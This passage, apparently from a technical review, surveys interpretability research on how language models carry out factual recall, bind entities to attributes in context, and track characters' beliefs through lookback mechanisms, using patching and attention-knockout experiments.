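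They also found that relation words can pick up information about the subject before a later head attends to them. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, a relation head in layer 26 attended only to the relation words, yet it promoted "basketball" after "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "soccer" after the same words about David Beckham. When they blocked attention from the relation words to the name, the head promoted the same set of sports whoever the player was.

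This relay is a particularly clear case of a later position using more than the earlier tokens themselves. The words "plays the sport of" are the same in both prompts, so the head can identify the player only from the vectors at those words.

### Other languages

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) repeated the analysis with three multilingual models, in English and up to ten other languages. XGLM and EuroLLM have the same general design as GPT-2, while mT5 has a separate encoder that processes the input before the decoder writes the answer. In all three, blocking attention to the subject had the largest effect in the later layers. Blocking attention to the relation had an effect throughout the layers, with an early and a late peak in EuroLLM and mT5, so information about the relation did not clearly arrive before information about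 the subject.

Extraction also differed in XGLM and EuroLLM. In most languages other than English, MLP layers at the final position often produced the answer without attention having produced it first. In these cases, attention may deliver information from earlier positions that the final position has to process further to get the attribute.

Patching experiments show at which layers the model combines the requested attribute with the subject. Researchers saved the final position's vector from a prompt such as "The capital of France is" and inserted it, at the same layer, into "The language spoken in Germany is". Within a certain band of layers, the patch made the model answer "Berlin". The vector there encoded the request for a capital but not the answer, so the model completed the request with the country in the second prompt. At higher layers, the same patch produced "Paris". Both accounts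 of extraction can explain these results, since the inserted vector might query the subject or might simply raise the scores of all capitals.

In a variant of the experiment, inserting a vector from an English prompt into a prompt in another language about a different subject often led the model to give the right answer for the second prompt's subject, but in English. A final position set up for English could thus use a subject that the model had read in another language. The information it takes from the name seems to be largely independent of language, with the exact output word settled later. Vocabulary projection is therefore a poor guide to what attention transfers.

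### Models without ordinary attention

Each layer of a Mamba model carries a fixed-size state that it updates at every token, instead of keeping a key-value cache. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies causal tracing to such a model. As in transformers, restoring components in the middle layers had strong effects at the last token of the subject, and restoring later layers mattered most at the last token of the prompt.

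Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, blocked information between individual positions. This is possible because one can write the state update as a sum over earlier tokens. The weight that position $r$ gives to an earlier position $c$ is roughly

$$M_{rc} = C_r \Big(\prod_{t} A_t\Big) B_c$$

where $B_c$ controls what enters the state at $c$, the product of the $A_t$ gives how much survives until $r$, and $C_r$ controls what $r$ reads out. Setting $M_{rc}$ to zero has the same purpose as masking an attention edge. They compared GPT-2, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba on 672 queries that all of them answered correctly, and later added Llama 3 and Mistral models.

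Blocking information from the subject in the upper-middle layers lowered the answer's probability in every model, but the rest of the pattern differed between architectures. GPT-2 depended on the relation words in early layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in late layers and showed no special reliance on the first position. The late transfer from the subject is therefore the most general part of the three-step account.

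In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, blocking the final position from using its own input in the last layers made the right answer much more probable. In Mamba-1 the probability rose to nearly 1, even for queries where it had been low. Removing information can hardly explain so high a probability, so the block must be disturbing the calculation in some other way, which is a reason for caution about the method. Endy and colleagues did not explain the effect.

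They also blocked only some of the channels within each layer. Blocking the third of the channels whose contents fade most slowly did nearly as much damage as blocking all of them, and blocking the fastest-fading third did almost none. One would expect this if the subject's information has to last for several tokens. As with any knockout, the result doesn't show whether later positions take the subject's name or facts that the model worked out at the subject's position.

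### Newer transformers

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models with causal tracing. In GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP layers at the last token of the name helped recover the answer, as earlier work suggests. In Qwen models and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, restoring early attention layers helped more.

A follow-up test did not confirm this. When Choe and colleagues put the corrupted output back into those attention layers, the recovery barely shrank. They think the test didn't suppress attention enough, and rely on a third test, which zeroes the outputs of whole layers and whose results again favour attention. Because the results conflict, the claim about Qwen is uncertain. Attention at the last word of a name also gathers information from the earlier words, as from "Beats" to "Music" in "Beats Music",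 so the result may partly reflect how the model identifies the subject of the prompt. The result concerns how the subject's vector gets its contents, not whether later positions use them.

Models that process images can be asked about a subject that appears only in a picture. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B relied on early layers at the subject's positions and middle to late layers at the final position, whether the subject was given as a word or a picture. Three LLaVA models, built by adding image input to existing language models, did not use the early MLP layers in this way for pictures, although the underlying language models did for words. A model therefore does not always carry out enrichment at the subject's position, even when its weights can do it.

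The best recent evidence on enrichment comes from Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Their first test freezes the name's vectors at layer $\ell$ by copying them into every higher layer:

$$x_e^{\ell+k} \leftarrow x_e^{\ell} \quad \text{for all } k > 0$$

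The index $e$ stands for the positions of the name. The experiment finds the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German". It resembles the earlier patching experiment in GPT-2, but measures the answer instead of extraction events. For most facts, this layer was in the early to middle part of the model, so the model did not need the higher layers at the name's positions.

Hochman and colleagues then searched for the layers below that point that the model needed. They ran the name through a few chosen layers and filled the skipped ones with vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still output "German", they counted the skipped layers as unnecessary. In their illustration, the search skips to layer 4 and then to layer 8. Most facts needed more than one layer, often with gaps between them. For most facts, they also found at least one alternative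 set of layers, usually deeper and longer, that could produce the same answer.

The search may sometimes identify layers that don't compute the fact. Later positions can read the Gates vectors in the skipped layers, so a layer may count as necessary only because "English" would otherwise reach the answer from there. The freezing test avoids this problem, but it gives high layers vectors from lower ones, which may be in an unfamiliar format. If the model still answers correctly when the name is frozen at layer 9, as in the illustration, the higher layers can evidently use vectors from that depth. If freezing the name one layer lower then makes the model fail, the cause is much more likely to be a missing step of computation than a difference in format.

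## Binding: how a query finds the right earlier position

In factual recall, the link between "Beats Music" and "Apple" comes from the model's weights. When a prompt states something new, the model has to hold the link in its internal vectors instead. *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses prompts which state that "Alice lives in the capital city of France" and "Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand", then ask which city Bob lives in. To answer "Bangkok", the model has to connect Thailand with Bob. The vector that enters the first layer at "Thailand" doesn't contain that connection, since it would be the same if Alice lived there. Connecting the right items is known as the binding problem.

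A model could link Bob to Thailand while reading the context, by storing something at "Thailand" that marks the country as Bob's. Or it could work out which country goes with Bob from the word order, once it reaches the question. Only a stored mark would give later positions something beyond the earlier tokens and their order. Most of the evidence supports a stored mark, but researchers disagree about what it consists of.

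### Binding IDs

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model gives each pair an abstract label, a binding ID, and stores it with both members of the pair. They call the names entities and the countries attributes, and number the pairs from $k = 0$. Let $Z_{E_k}$ and $Z_{A_k}$ be the residual vectors, at all layers, at the positions of the $k$-th entity $e_k$ and the $k$-th attribute $a_k$. According to the hypothesis, there are binding functions $\Gamma_E$ and $\Gamma_A$ such that one can make the replacements

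$$Z_{E_k} \to \Gamma_E(e_k, k), \qquad Z_{A_k} \to \Gamma_A(a_k, k)$$

without changing any answer. The vectors at "Thailand" would then hold the country and the index 1, but not the name "Bob". To answer a question about Bob, the model would look for the attribute with the same index. The alternative is direct binding, in which the vectors at "Thailand" record that it is Bob's home.

A property called factorizability distinguishes the two. Suppose a second prompt puts Carol in the capital of Japan and David in the capital of Peru, and a researcher copies the vectors at "Peru" over those at "Thailand". If the copied vectors hold "Peru, index 1", the model should now answer "Lima" when asked about Bob, but if they hold "Peru, home of David", they will not match Bob.

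In LLaMA-30B, the swaps gave the results expected from binding IDs. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced only the country's vectors, a question about the original name made the new country's capital probable, and the other pair was unaffected. When they replaced both the name's and the country's vectors, asking about the new name led to the new capital, while asking about the old name gave all the candidates roughly equal probabilities. They kept the vectors at the other context positions fixed, so the swap could not work by changing how the model processed the rest of the context.

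The other test, position independence, checks whether the model finds the country by its location in the text. LLaMA applies position information inside the attention calculation rather than adding it to the residual stream, so a researcher can change a vector's apparent position without changing its contents. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the apparent positions of the two names until they had swapped, and did the same with the countries. Moving the names hardly changed the model's answers. Moving the countries changed them only slightly, making the model somewhat more likely to choose whichever country came later.

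So the model does not look up the pair by location when reading. But the ID may still come from word order, because the model computed the vectors before the move and could have recorded "second" in them.

### Adding and swapping ID vectors

The simplest form of the hypothesis is that the model adds one vector for the word and one for the ID:

$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k), \qquad \Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)$$

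If so, subtracting the average vector at the first country from the average vector at the second cancels the contribution of the words and leaves $\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. Feng and Steinhardt estimated this difference from 500 samples. They added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second, which should swap the two IDs. They did the same for the names and scored the answers against the original pairing.

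| Edit | Accuracy, first name | Accuracy, second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' IDs | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' IDs | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city, whereas an edit that only disrupted the model would leave accuracy near 0.50. Exchanging both sets of IDs restored the original answers. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

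The prompt's wording stayed the same, so the answer depends on something in the cache that the tokens at those positions don't contain. The ID differences come from ordinary processing of similar prompts, which makes them better evidence about normal use than the concepts that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues injected. The amount of information is small, though. A tag that distinguishes $n$ pairs carries $\log_2 n$ bits, which is one bit for two pairs.

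IDs from one task often work in another. With three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt removed the differences between the IDs, which lowered accuracy to about chance (0.33). They then added differences taken from various tasks. Differences from the same task restored accuracy to 0.88, and differences from prompts that list all the names before all the countries restored it to 0.87. Differences from a task about coloured shapes gave 0.71, and random differences gave 0.31. Mixtures of ID vectors also worked as IDs if the two pairs' vectors were far enough apart. The swaps succeeded on most tasks, and more reliably in larger LLaMA and Pythia models.

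Multiple-choice questions are an exception. Feng and Steinhardt gave Tulu-13B the options before the question, with "Negative" as option C and "Positive" as option A. A second prompt swapped the letters. They copied only the vectors at the last part of each option word and the whitespace after it from one prompt to the other. The words and their order were the same in both prompts, so the binding IDs were too. If the model relied on those IDs, copying the vectors should have had no effect, but it reversed almost all the answers. The vectors must have contained the letter, as direct binding predicts.

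### Ordering IDs

In most of these prompts, the second name goes with the second country, so a binding ID could simply be a record of order. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked for such a record in prompts that place seven objects in seven boxes. The prompts begin "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M" and end with a query such as "Box Z contains the".

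Dai and colleagues collected the vectors at the box's letter in the query from 1,000 prompts and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, most clearly around layer 8, one direction arranged the boxes by their order in the list. They call the value along this direction an ordering ID. Nobody could tell from the letter "Z" alone that its box came first, so attention must have brought information from the context to the query.

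To test whether the answer depends on the ordering ID, they changed the vector $x$ at the query's letter to

$$x^{*} = x + \alpha B^{\top}(Bx + \beta v)$$

where $B$ projects onto a subspace of a few directions, $v$ is a fixed step along the ordering direction, $\beta$ is the number of steps and $\alpha$ scales the edit. One step changed the content of Box Z from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". The steps did not match the list exactly. In the same example a third step still gave "map", and the fourth skipped an item. On average, however, each object's logit peaked at about the number of steps that corresponds to its place. The method also worked in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

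Adding filler words at the start of the prompt moves every item to a later position without changing the order of the list. The ordering direction correlated strongly with the order and hardly at all with the length of the filler, so it does not simply encode a token's position.

Dai and colleagues also rewrote the lists so that they no longer put anything in a box, for instance by saying that the bell and Box F are "scattered around". The ordering IDs of objects and boxes still correlated strongly, though slightly less than before. The IDs therefore mainly record order, whether or not the text connects the items, and two items may share an ID only because they occupy the same place in the list. Order may not fully explain the IDs, though. In lists that put several objects in one box, the IDs of an object and its own box still tended to be closer than those of arbitrary pairs. Separate counts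 of objects and boxes would not obviously produce this pattern.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, extended the lists to 20 groups of items and found that order is not enough. They distinguish three mechanisms by the information the final position holds just before it retrieves the answer. An example context is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves.

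- In the *positional* mechanism, the final position holds the number of the group that contains the query word, here 4, and retrieves the item from that group.
- In the *lexical* mechanism, it holds the query word "Tim" and retrieves the item stored with that word.
- In the *reflexive* mechanism, it holds a pointer to the answer "tea" and retrieves that item if the context contains it.

All three lead to "tea", so normal runs can't distinguish them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore wrote a second prompt in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They saved the whole vector at the second prompt's final position and inserted it into the run on the original prompt.

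| Information in the inserted vector that determines the answer | Answer in the original context |
|---|---|
| Group 2 (positional) | jam |
| The word "Ann" (lexical) | ale |
| A pointer to "pie" (reflexive) | pie |
| None | tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the inserted vector may contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. In a further test, the second prompt said that Ann loved cod, and the original prompt didn't mention cod. When the researchers inserted the vector at the usual layer, the last one before retrieval, the model did not answer "cod". It did when they inserted the vector one layer higher, so the model doesn't generally avoid naming items missing from the original prompt. At the lower layer, the vector evidently held a reference that needed a matching item in the context.

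The causal mask explains why a model would need such a pointer. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the context, so the vectors at "Tim" cannot contain "tea" and the lexical mechanism has nothing to match. But a pointer to "Tim" can move forward to that "tea", then to "tea" in the question, and then to the final position.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran two tasks on nine Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and all ten tasks on two of those models. The positional mechanism dominated for groups at the start and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle. For middle groups, the model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first. Many answers that no mechanism predicted came from groups near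 the one the positional mechanism indicated.

The positional mechanism seems to weaken because the model represents the middle of a list less distinctly. Probes easily identified the first and last groups from their vectors, but the vectors of the middle groups overlapped, and the overlap increased as the list grew from 5 groups to 20. If groups 9 and 10 have nearly the same tag, attention can't select one without also giving weight to the other. The ID swaps in LLaMA showed the same confusion when two ID vectors were close together. It is unclear why models represent the middle so poorly.

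To describe how the mechanisms combine, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a score for each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

$i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms indicate. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list, and the other two terms each raise the score of a single group. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the formula's probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. Always choosing the group $i_P$ scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability. The comparison uses averages over 150 patched runs for each combination of indices, so it is weaker evidence of how well the formula predicts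 individual answers.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used attention knockout to trace where the final position gets the information it searches with. When the prompt asked which box held the medicine, blocking attention from the final position to "medicine" in the question, in layers 11 to 16, lowered accuracy from 98 to 37 per cent. Blocking attention to the next token as well lowered it to 8 per cent. The final position therefore gets this information mainly from the query word.

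Whether the model must add information from the context to the query word depends on the order within the group. When the answer came first, blocking the query word from its earlier occurrence and the token after that occurrence in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6 per cent. When the answer came last, accuracy stayed at 90 per cent even with the query word blocked from all the listed items at every layer. In that case the model can search with the word "medicine" alone, but the vectors at the right box must still contain some information about the medicine to produce a match.

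A box that carries the identity of its contents is close to direct binding, which the factorizability test appeared to exclude. But that test used only two pairs, one at the beginning of the list and one at the end, where the positional mechanism is strongest, so it could not rule out a larger role for lexical information in longer lists.

### How training shapes binding

A network can also learn to solve this kind of task without an abstract tag. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch and used the flip rate to measure how much they relied on abstract representations. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts on which swapping the estimated representations produces exactly the answer expected from the swap.

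In their binding task, the network received two entity-attribute pairs made of arbitrary tokens, followed by one of the entities. The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 per cent with all the larger vocabularies tested. It fell from 100 to 44 per cent when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute. Varied data seem to favour an abstract tag, perhaps because regularities tied to particular tokens no longer help.

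A related task shows that correct answers reveal little about the mechanism. A transformer had to continue a sequence according to an ABA or ABB pattern. When each training token could fill only one role in the pattern, the network learned to answer nearly perfectly on prompts of the same kind, but its flip rate was close to zero. With small vocabularies, the flip rate eventually rose sharply when training continued far past the point of high accuracy. Li and Webb studied small networks on artificial sequences, so their results don't show whether or when large models go through such a change.

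Training on images can change which mechanism a model uses for text. In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on contexts such as "red circle and green triangle", followed by statements that assign an item to each shape. The model had to find the item for "red". After text-only training with up to eight objects, its accuracy on longer lists averaged 37.2 per cent. When they replaced the written contexts with pictures for a while and then returned to mostly text, accuracy averaged 69.5 per cent.

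The patching method from *Mixing Mechanisms* indicated that the text-only model relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism in its last layer. The model trained on images relied mainly on the lexical mechanism, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic binding. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so a rule based on sequence position stops working.

Buzeta and colleagues used knockouts and probes to trace information through the text-only model. At the query word "red", the model retrieves the place of "red" in the context. At "circle" in the later statement, it separately retrieves the place of the earlier "circle". It then matches the two places at the answering position. Probes at the shape's position in the context could decode its place well but its colour poorly. After training on images, colour became much easier to decode there, because attention now copied it to that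 position.

They conclude that the text-only model never represents "green circle" as a unit. Low decodability alone is weak evidence for "never", but together with the knockouts it is good evidence that a later position can find the right item by reading a place number, even when little about the item's colour can be decoded at the position where the shape appears.

In pretrained Qwen models, the versions trained on images also relied more on symbolic binding. The ratio of symbolic to positional effects rose from 1.819 in Qwen 3 to 2.463 in Qwen 3-VL, but only from 1.218 to 1.282 in the Qwen 2.5 models. Symbolic effects were larger than positional ones even in the text-only versions, so the difference is one of degree and less sharp than in the small models. The released versions may also differ in ways other than exposure to images.

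### From a successful swap to normal use

The ID swaps show that changing the vectors changes the answer. The model may not use the same route in a normal run, though, because an edit can act through a part of the network that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues show such a case in a toy network in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023).

A numerical version has three hidden units. Unit 1 copies the input but has no connection to the output. Unit 2 is always zero, though its connection to the output has a weight of 2. Unit 3 copies the input and determines the output. For an input of 1 the state is $(1, 0, 1)$, and for an input of 5 it is $(5, 0, 5)$.

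We can also patch the run on 5 into the run on 1 only along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The states differ by $(4, 0, 4)$, and the part of this difference along that direction is $(2, 2, 0)$. The patched state is $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. Replacing unit 3 gives the same output, but this patch produces it by switching on unit 2, which is zero in every normal run. Replacing units 1 and 2 completely would not change the output.

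*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case that Makelov and colleagues found in a real language model, on a task that requires choosing between names. Patching one direction in an MLP layer lowered the score difference between the right and the wrong name by 46.7 per cent, while patching the layer's whole output gave −8 per cent on the same measure. Such a gap does not prove an illusion, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine also had a larger effect than patching everything at its location. They recommend removing the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, then checking whether the effect survives and whether the remaining part varies across ordinary inputs.

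Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it includes intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the practical cases to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. Even if they are right about the definition, the toy network shows that a patch can change the answer along a direction the model doesn't normally use.

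This objection largely doesn't apply to the main binding experiments. The factorizability test and *Mixing Mechanisms* replace whole vectors with vectors from ordinary runs, so they don't isolate a direction that could activate a dormant part. The ID swaps add an average difference between ordinary vectors at the first and second places. That difference has no component along a direction that never varies with place, so adding it can't activate such a direction.

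The results from editing the ordering direction are less secure. With the published setting of $\alpha = 3$, the formula quadruples the component already in the subspace even when $\beta$ is zero, so some edited vectors may lie outside the normal range. Dai and colleagues got similar results by adding average differences between places, which makes it less likely that the effect is purely an artefact, although they scaled those differences too.

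A real effect doesn't establish what the tag contains or how retrieval works. The average difference between first and second place includes everything that distinguishes them, whether that is an abstract ID, a count or some other consequence of order. Li and Webb found a flip rate of 100 per cent in a network that has no attention and receives the whole sequence at once, so showing that attention looks up a matching tag requires evidence from knockouts as well as a successful swap.

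## Lookbacks: pointers, addresses and payloads in stories about beliefs

If attention finds the right earlier position by matching tags, the model has to put a copy of the tag at both the earlier position and the later one. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, searched for both copies in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. They gave it short stories about which characters know what is in each container, and found a recurring pattern they call a lookback.

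### Two copies of one reference

A lookback takes four steps:

1. At an early position, the model forms a reference, such as a tag that means "second character".
2. Attention copies the reference to a later position that holds some useful content. The copy there is the *address*, and the content beside it is the *payload*.
3. Attention also copies the reference to a still later position, where the model will need the content. This copy is the *pointer*.
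4. An attention head at that last position computes its query from the pointer. The query matches the key that comes from the address, and the head brings over the payload.

The pointer $p$ and the address $a$ can be different vectors. The dot product $(pW_Q)\cdot(aW_K)$ only has to be larger when both come from the same reference than when they come from different ones. The payload passes separately through $W_V$ and $W_O$.

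Prakash and colleagues suggest that, because the question comes after the story, the model stores addresses next to content that may become useful, then builds a pointer when it reaches the question.

The pattern resembles an induction head, a kind of attention head that continues repeated text. In "Aunt Sally … Aunt", another head has already copied "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", so the induction head can match the second "Aunt" to that copy and retrieve "Sally". This also involves an address and a payload, but the induction head uses the current token to find the address. In a lookback, attention must also bring the pointer to the current position, so the model can retrieve information unrelated to the current token, even when that token is just a colon.

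### One story, two lookbacks

A causal test requires pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and still make sense. Most existing collections of stories about beliefs don't provide them, so Prakash and colleagues built a dataset, CausalToM, from lists of 103 characters, 21 objects and 23 contents. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". Under the prompt's instructions, the model should answer "unknown" if the character has no belief about the container.

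On their account, the model first gives each character, object and drink an ordering ID, the tag for order of appearance that Dai and colleagues found. It tags Bob, the bottle and the beer as the first character, object and drink, and Carla, the cup and the coffee as the second.

The *binding lookback* then finds the drink's ID. At the word "coffee" in the story, attention brings in the IDs of Carla and the cup, which form the address. The payload is coffee's ID, "second drink". Attention also copies the IDs of Carla and the cup from the story to the words "Carla" and "cup" in the question, and from there to the final colon, where they form the pointer. The pointer matches the address at "coffee", so attention brings "second drink" to the colon.

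The *answer lookback* turns this ID into a word. The pointer is now "second drink" at the colon, the address is the same ID at "coffee", and the payload is the word "coffee". If the question had paired Carla with the bottle, the colon would hold "second character" and "first object". Neither drink has that combination as its address, so the answer should be "unknown".

Prakash and colleagues located these steps by patching vectors one layer at a time. The table lists the layers where a patch had the predicted effect.

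| Layers | Position | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 to 34 | Characters and objects in the story | Their ordering IDs |
| 33 to 38 | The drinks | IDs of the character and object (address), ID of the drink (payload) |
| 34 to 52 | The final colon | ID of the right drink (answer pointer) |
| 52 to 56 | The final colon | Attention fetches the word |

### An answer from neither run

The most convincing experiment, run on 80 pairs of stories, patches only the final colon by copying its vector from a donor run into the original run. In the original run, the model reads the story above and answers "coffee". In the donor run, Carla's cup comes first and contains tea, and Bob's bottle comes second and contains another new drink. The question is the same, so the model answers "tea".

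Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. Patching at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently changed it to "beer", which was not the answer in either run.

The answer "beer" makes sense only if the patched vector held a reference to the first drink, which the model then looked up in the original story. The donor story doesn't mention beer, so the vector can't have contained that word. If attention had copied the donor story's answer to the colon, the patch would have produced "tea", and if the colon had held nothing relevant, the answer would have stayed "coffee". A reference by name would not have produced "beer" either, because looking up "Carla" in the original story gives "coffee".

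The test doesn't show which reference the colon held. In these stories the first character puts the first drink in the first object, so "first drink" and "first character, first object" both lead to "beer". There is therefore very good evidence that the colon holds a reference before it holds a word, but weaker evidence that the model exchanges one reference for another along the way.

To test the address, Prakash and colleagues used a donor story with the same two sentences in reverse order. They replaced the vectors at "beer" and "coffee" with the donor's vectors at the same words. Each drink kept its word but received the tags of the other place. The answer changed from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably at layers 33 to 38. As in the binding-ID swaps, the prompt's wording stayed the same, so the answer depends on something the model computed at the drinks' positions.

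In another test, the researchers altered the original reference by replacing the vectors at the characters and objects with vectors for the same words from a story in the opposite order. This alone seldom changed the answer, as one would expect if the address and the pointer both come from the altered reference and still match. They then repeated the patch while holding the vectors at the drinks fixed, so that only the pointer could change. With patches at layers 20 to 34, the model now named the other drink. This difference is hard to explain unless the model makes two copies of the reference.

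### When one character can see the other

Some of the stories add that Bob can observe Carla's actions but Carla can't observe Bob's, so Bob knows what is in the cup although he never touched it. Prakash and colleagues propose a *visibility lookback* for these stories. The model forms a visibility ID at the sentence about who sees whom. One copy stays there as the address, and another goes to the words of the question and answer as the pointer. When the pointer matches the address, attention brings over information about the observed character.

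In the original story for this test, one character can't see the other, so the right answer is "unknown". In the donor story, that character can see the other. A successful patch changes the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink.

| Positions patched | Layers at which the patch worked |
|---|---|
| The visibility sentence | 10 to 23 |
| The question and answer tokens | After 31 |
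| Both | From 10 on |

From layer 24 to layer 31, patching the original sentence or the later tokens alone doesn't work, but patching both does. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between pointer and address. By layer 24, the later tokens already have their pointer from the original sentence, so patching only the sentence changes the address but not the pointer, and patching only the later tokens does the reverse. Patching both makes the two copies match again, so the lookback can proceed.

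But ordinary copying could leave the same gap. Suppose attention copies a "can see" signal forward in eight equal parts, one per layer, and the answer changes only if nearly all the parts change. Halfway through, patching the sentence changes only the four parts not yet copied, and patching the question changes only the four already copied. Neither patch alone is enough to change the answer, but together they change all eight parts. The visibility result is therefore weaker evidence for a pointer and an address than the result from patching the colon, where copying and looking up predict different words.

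The payload of the visibility lookback is also uncertain. With only two characters, the observed one is always "the other one", so the payload could be Carla's ordering ID, a signal that Bob knows about both drinks, or something else. To narrow this down, Prakash and colleagues used attention knockout to block the second visibility sentence from attending to the first, to the story sentence about the observed character, or to both. Each block made the model less likely to give the predicted answer.

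They attribute the damage up to about layer 15 to missing character IDs that the model needs for the people named in the sentence. Because the damage continued in later layers, they speculate that the payload includes the observed character's ID, though this is only one of several candidates.

### Other models and other stories

Most of the models Prakash and colleagues tested could not do the task reliably. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 72.2 per cent of questions correctly without visibility statements and 31.0 per cent with them. Three models scored above 80 per cent on both kinds of story: Llama-3-70B-Instruct (95.2 and 92.3), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (96.2 and 91.2) and Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (88.3 and 97.0).

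The researchers repeated the whole-vector patches on the Qwen model and the larger Llama model, again with 80 stories per experiment, and report the same mechanism in both. When they extended the stories to three characters, objects and drinks, all three models could still answer if the stories had no visibility statements, but none could answer consistently if they did. The results of patching Qwen2.5-14B were again consistent with the binding and answer lookbacks. However, three items is a short list, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models rely much less on order in the middle of long lists, so a lookback in a longer story may also need the names.

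Prakash and colleagues also tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama on BigToM, a benchmark with less uniform stories, some of which involve false beliefs. In one example, the right answer to the original question is "almond milk", the second of two possibilities. The donor run uses an unrelated story in which the right answer, "thrilling plot", comes first. Patching the final position at layers 33 to 51 made the model answer "oat milk", the first possibility in the original story. The two stories share so little that it is hard to see what else the patched vector could have contributed besides order. After layer 59, the patch made the model answer "thrilling plot".

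The visibility results were similar. Patching the visibility sentence worked up to layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26. Prakash and colleagues call the BigToM evidence preliminary because they could not repeat every experiment with its stories.

The pointer is also encoded along significantly different directions at the final position in the two datasets. The model seems to carry out the same steps with different internal representations. A direction that controls the pointer in CausalToM may therefore be useless for reading or editing it in another kind of text.

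### Tags from computation, words from tokens

The answer lookback ends by fetching the word "coffee", which is the identity of the token at that position. These experiments don't show that the later position needs anything more from its final fetch. Earlier computation supplies the information that determines which word is fetched. The token "coffee" doesn't contain its place in the story or its relation to Carla and the cup, and the model gathers that relation at "coffee" before it reaches the question. With two drinks, however, all these tags together carry only one bit, as binding IDs do for two pairs.

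The uniform stories limit what one can conclude. They tie the order of characters, objects and drinks together, and the prompt includes six rules for answering. Stories that introduce characters and objects in a less regular order could separate the IDs, and might show that the model uses something other than these IDs.

All the patching samples are stories that the model answered correctly. This selection matters less than it does for knockout, because a patch that merely disrupted the model would not consistently turn "coffee" into "beer". But the results cover only cases in which the procedure works, so they don't explain what smaller models do when they fail, or where the larger ones go wrong on stories with three characters and visibility statements.

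Prakash and colleagues also wrote down the algorithm before they tested it, then measured how often a patched model gave the answer the algorithm predicts. Any other algorithm with the same predictions would pass the same test. For example, the test does not settle the identity of the colon's reference or rule out gradual copying as the explanation of the visibility gap.

CausalToM also does not test false beliefs. Its characters either know what is in a container or have no belief about it, so asking "what does Carla believe the cup contains?" amounts to asking "what did Carla put in the cup?" The lookback may therefore be a general way to retrieve facts from a story.

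Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used prompts in which belief and reality conflict, for instance when Anna believes that a cup is blue but it is really red. They fitted a small subspace that controls which colour the model reports. A subspace fitted on questions about belief changed answers about reality almost as strongly, and vice versa. The subspace therefore holds a colour without marking it as believed or real. A linear probe at the colour word could still distinguish belief from reality perfectly.

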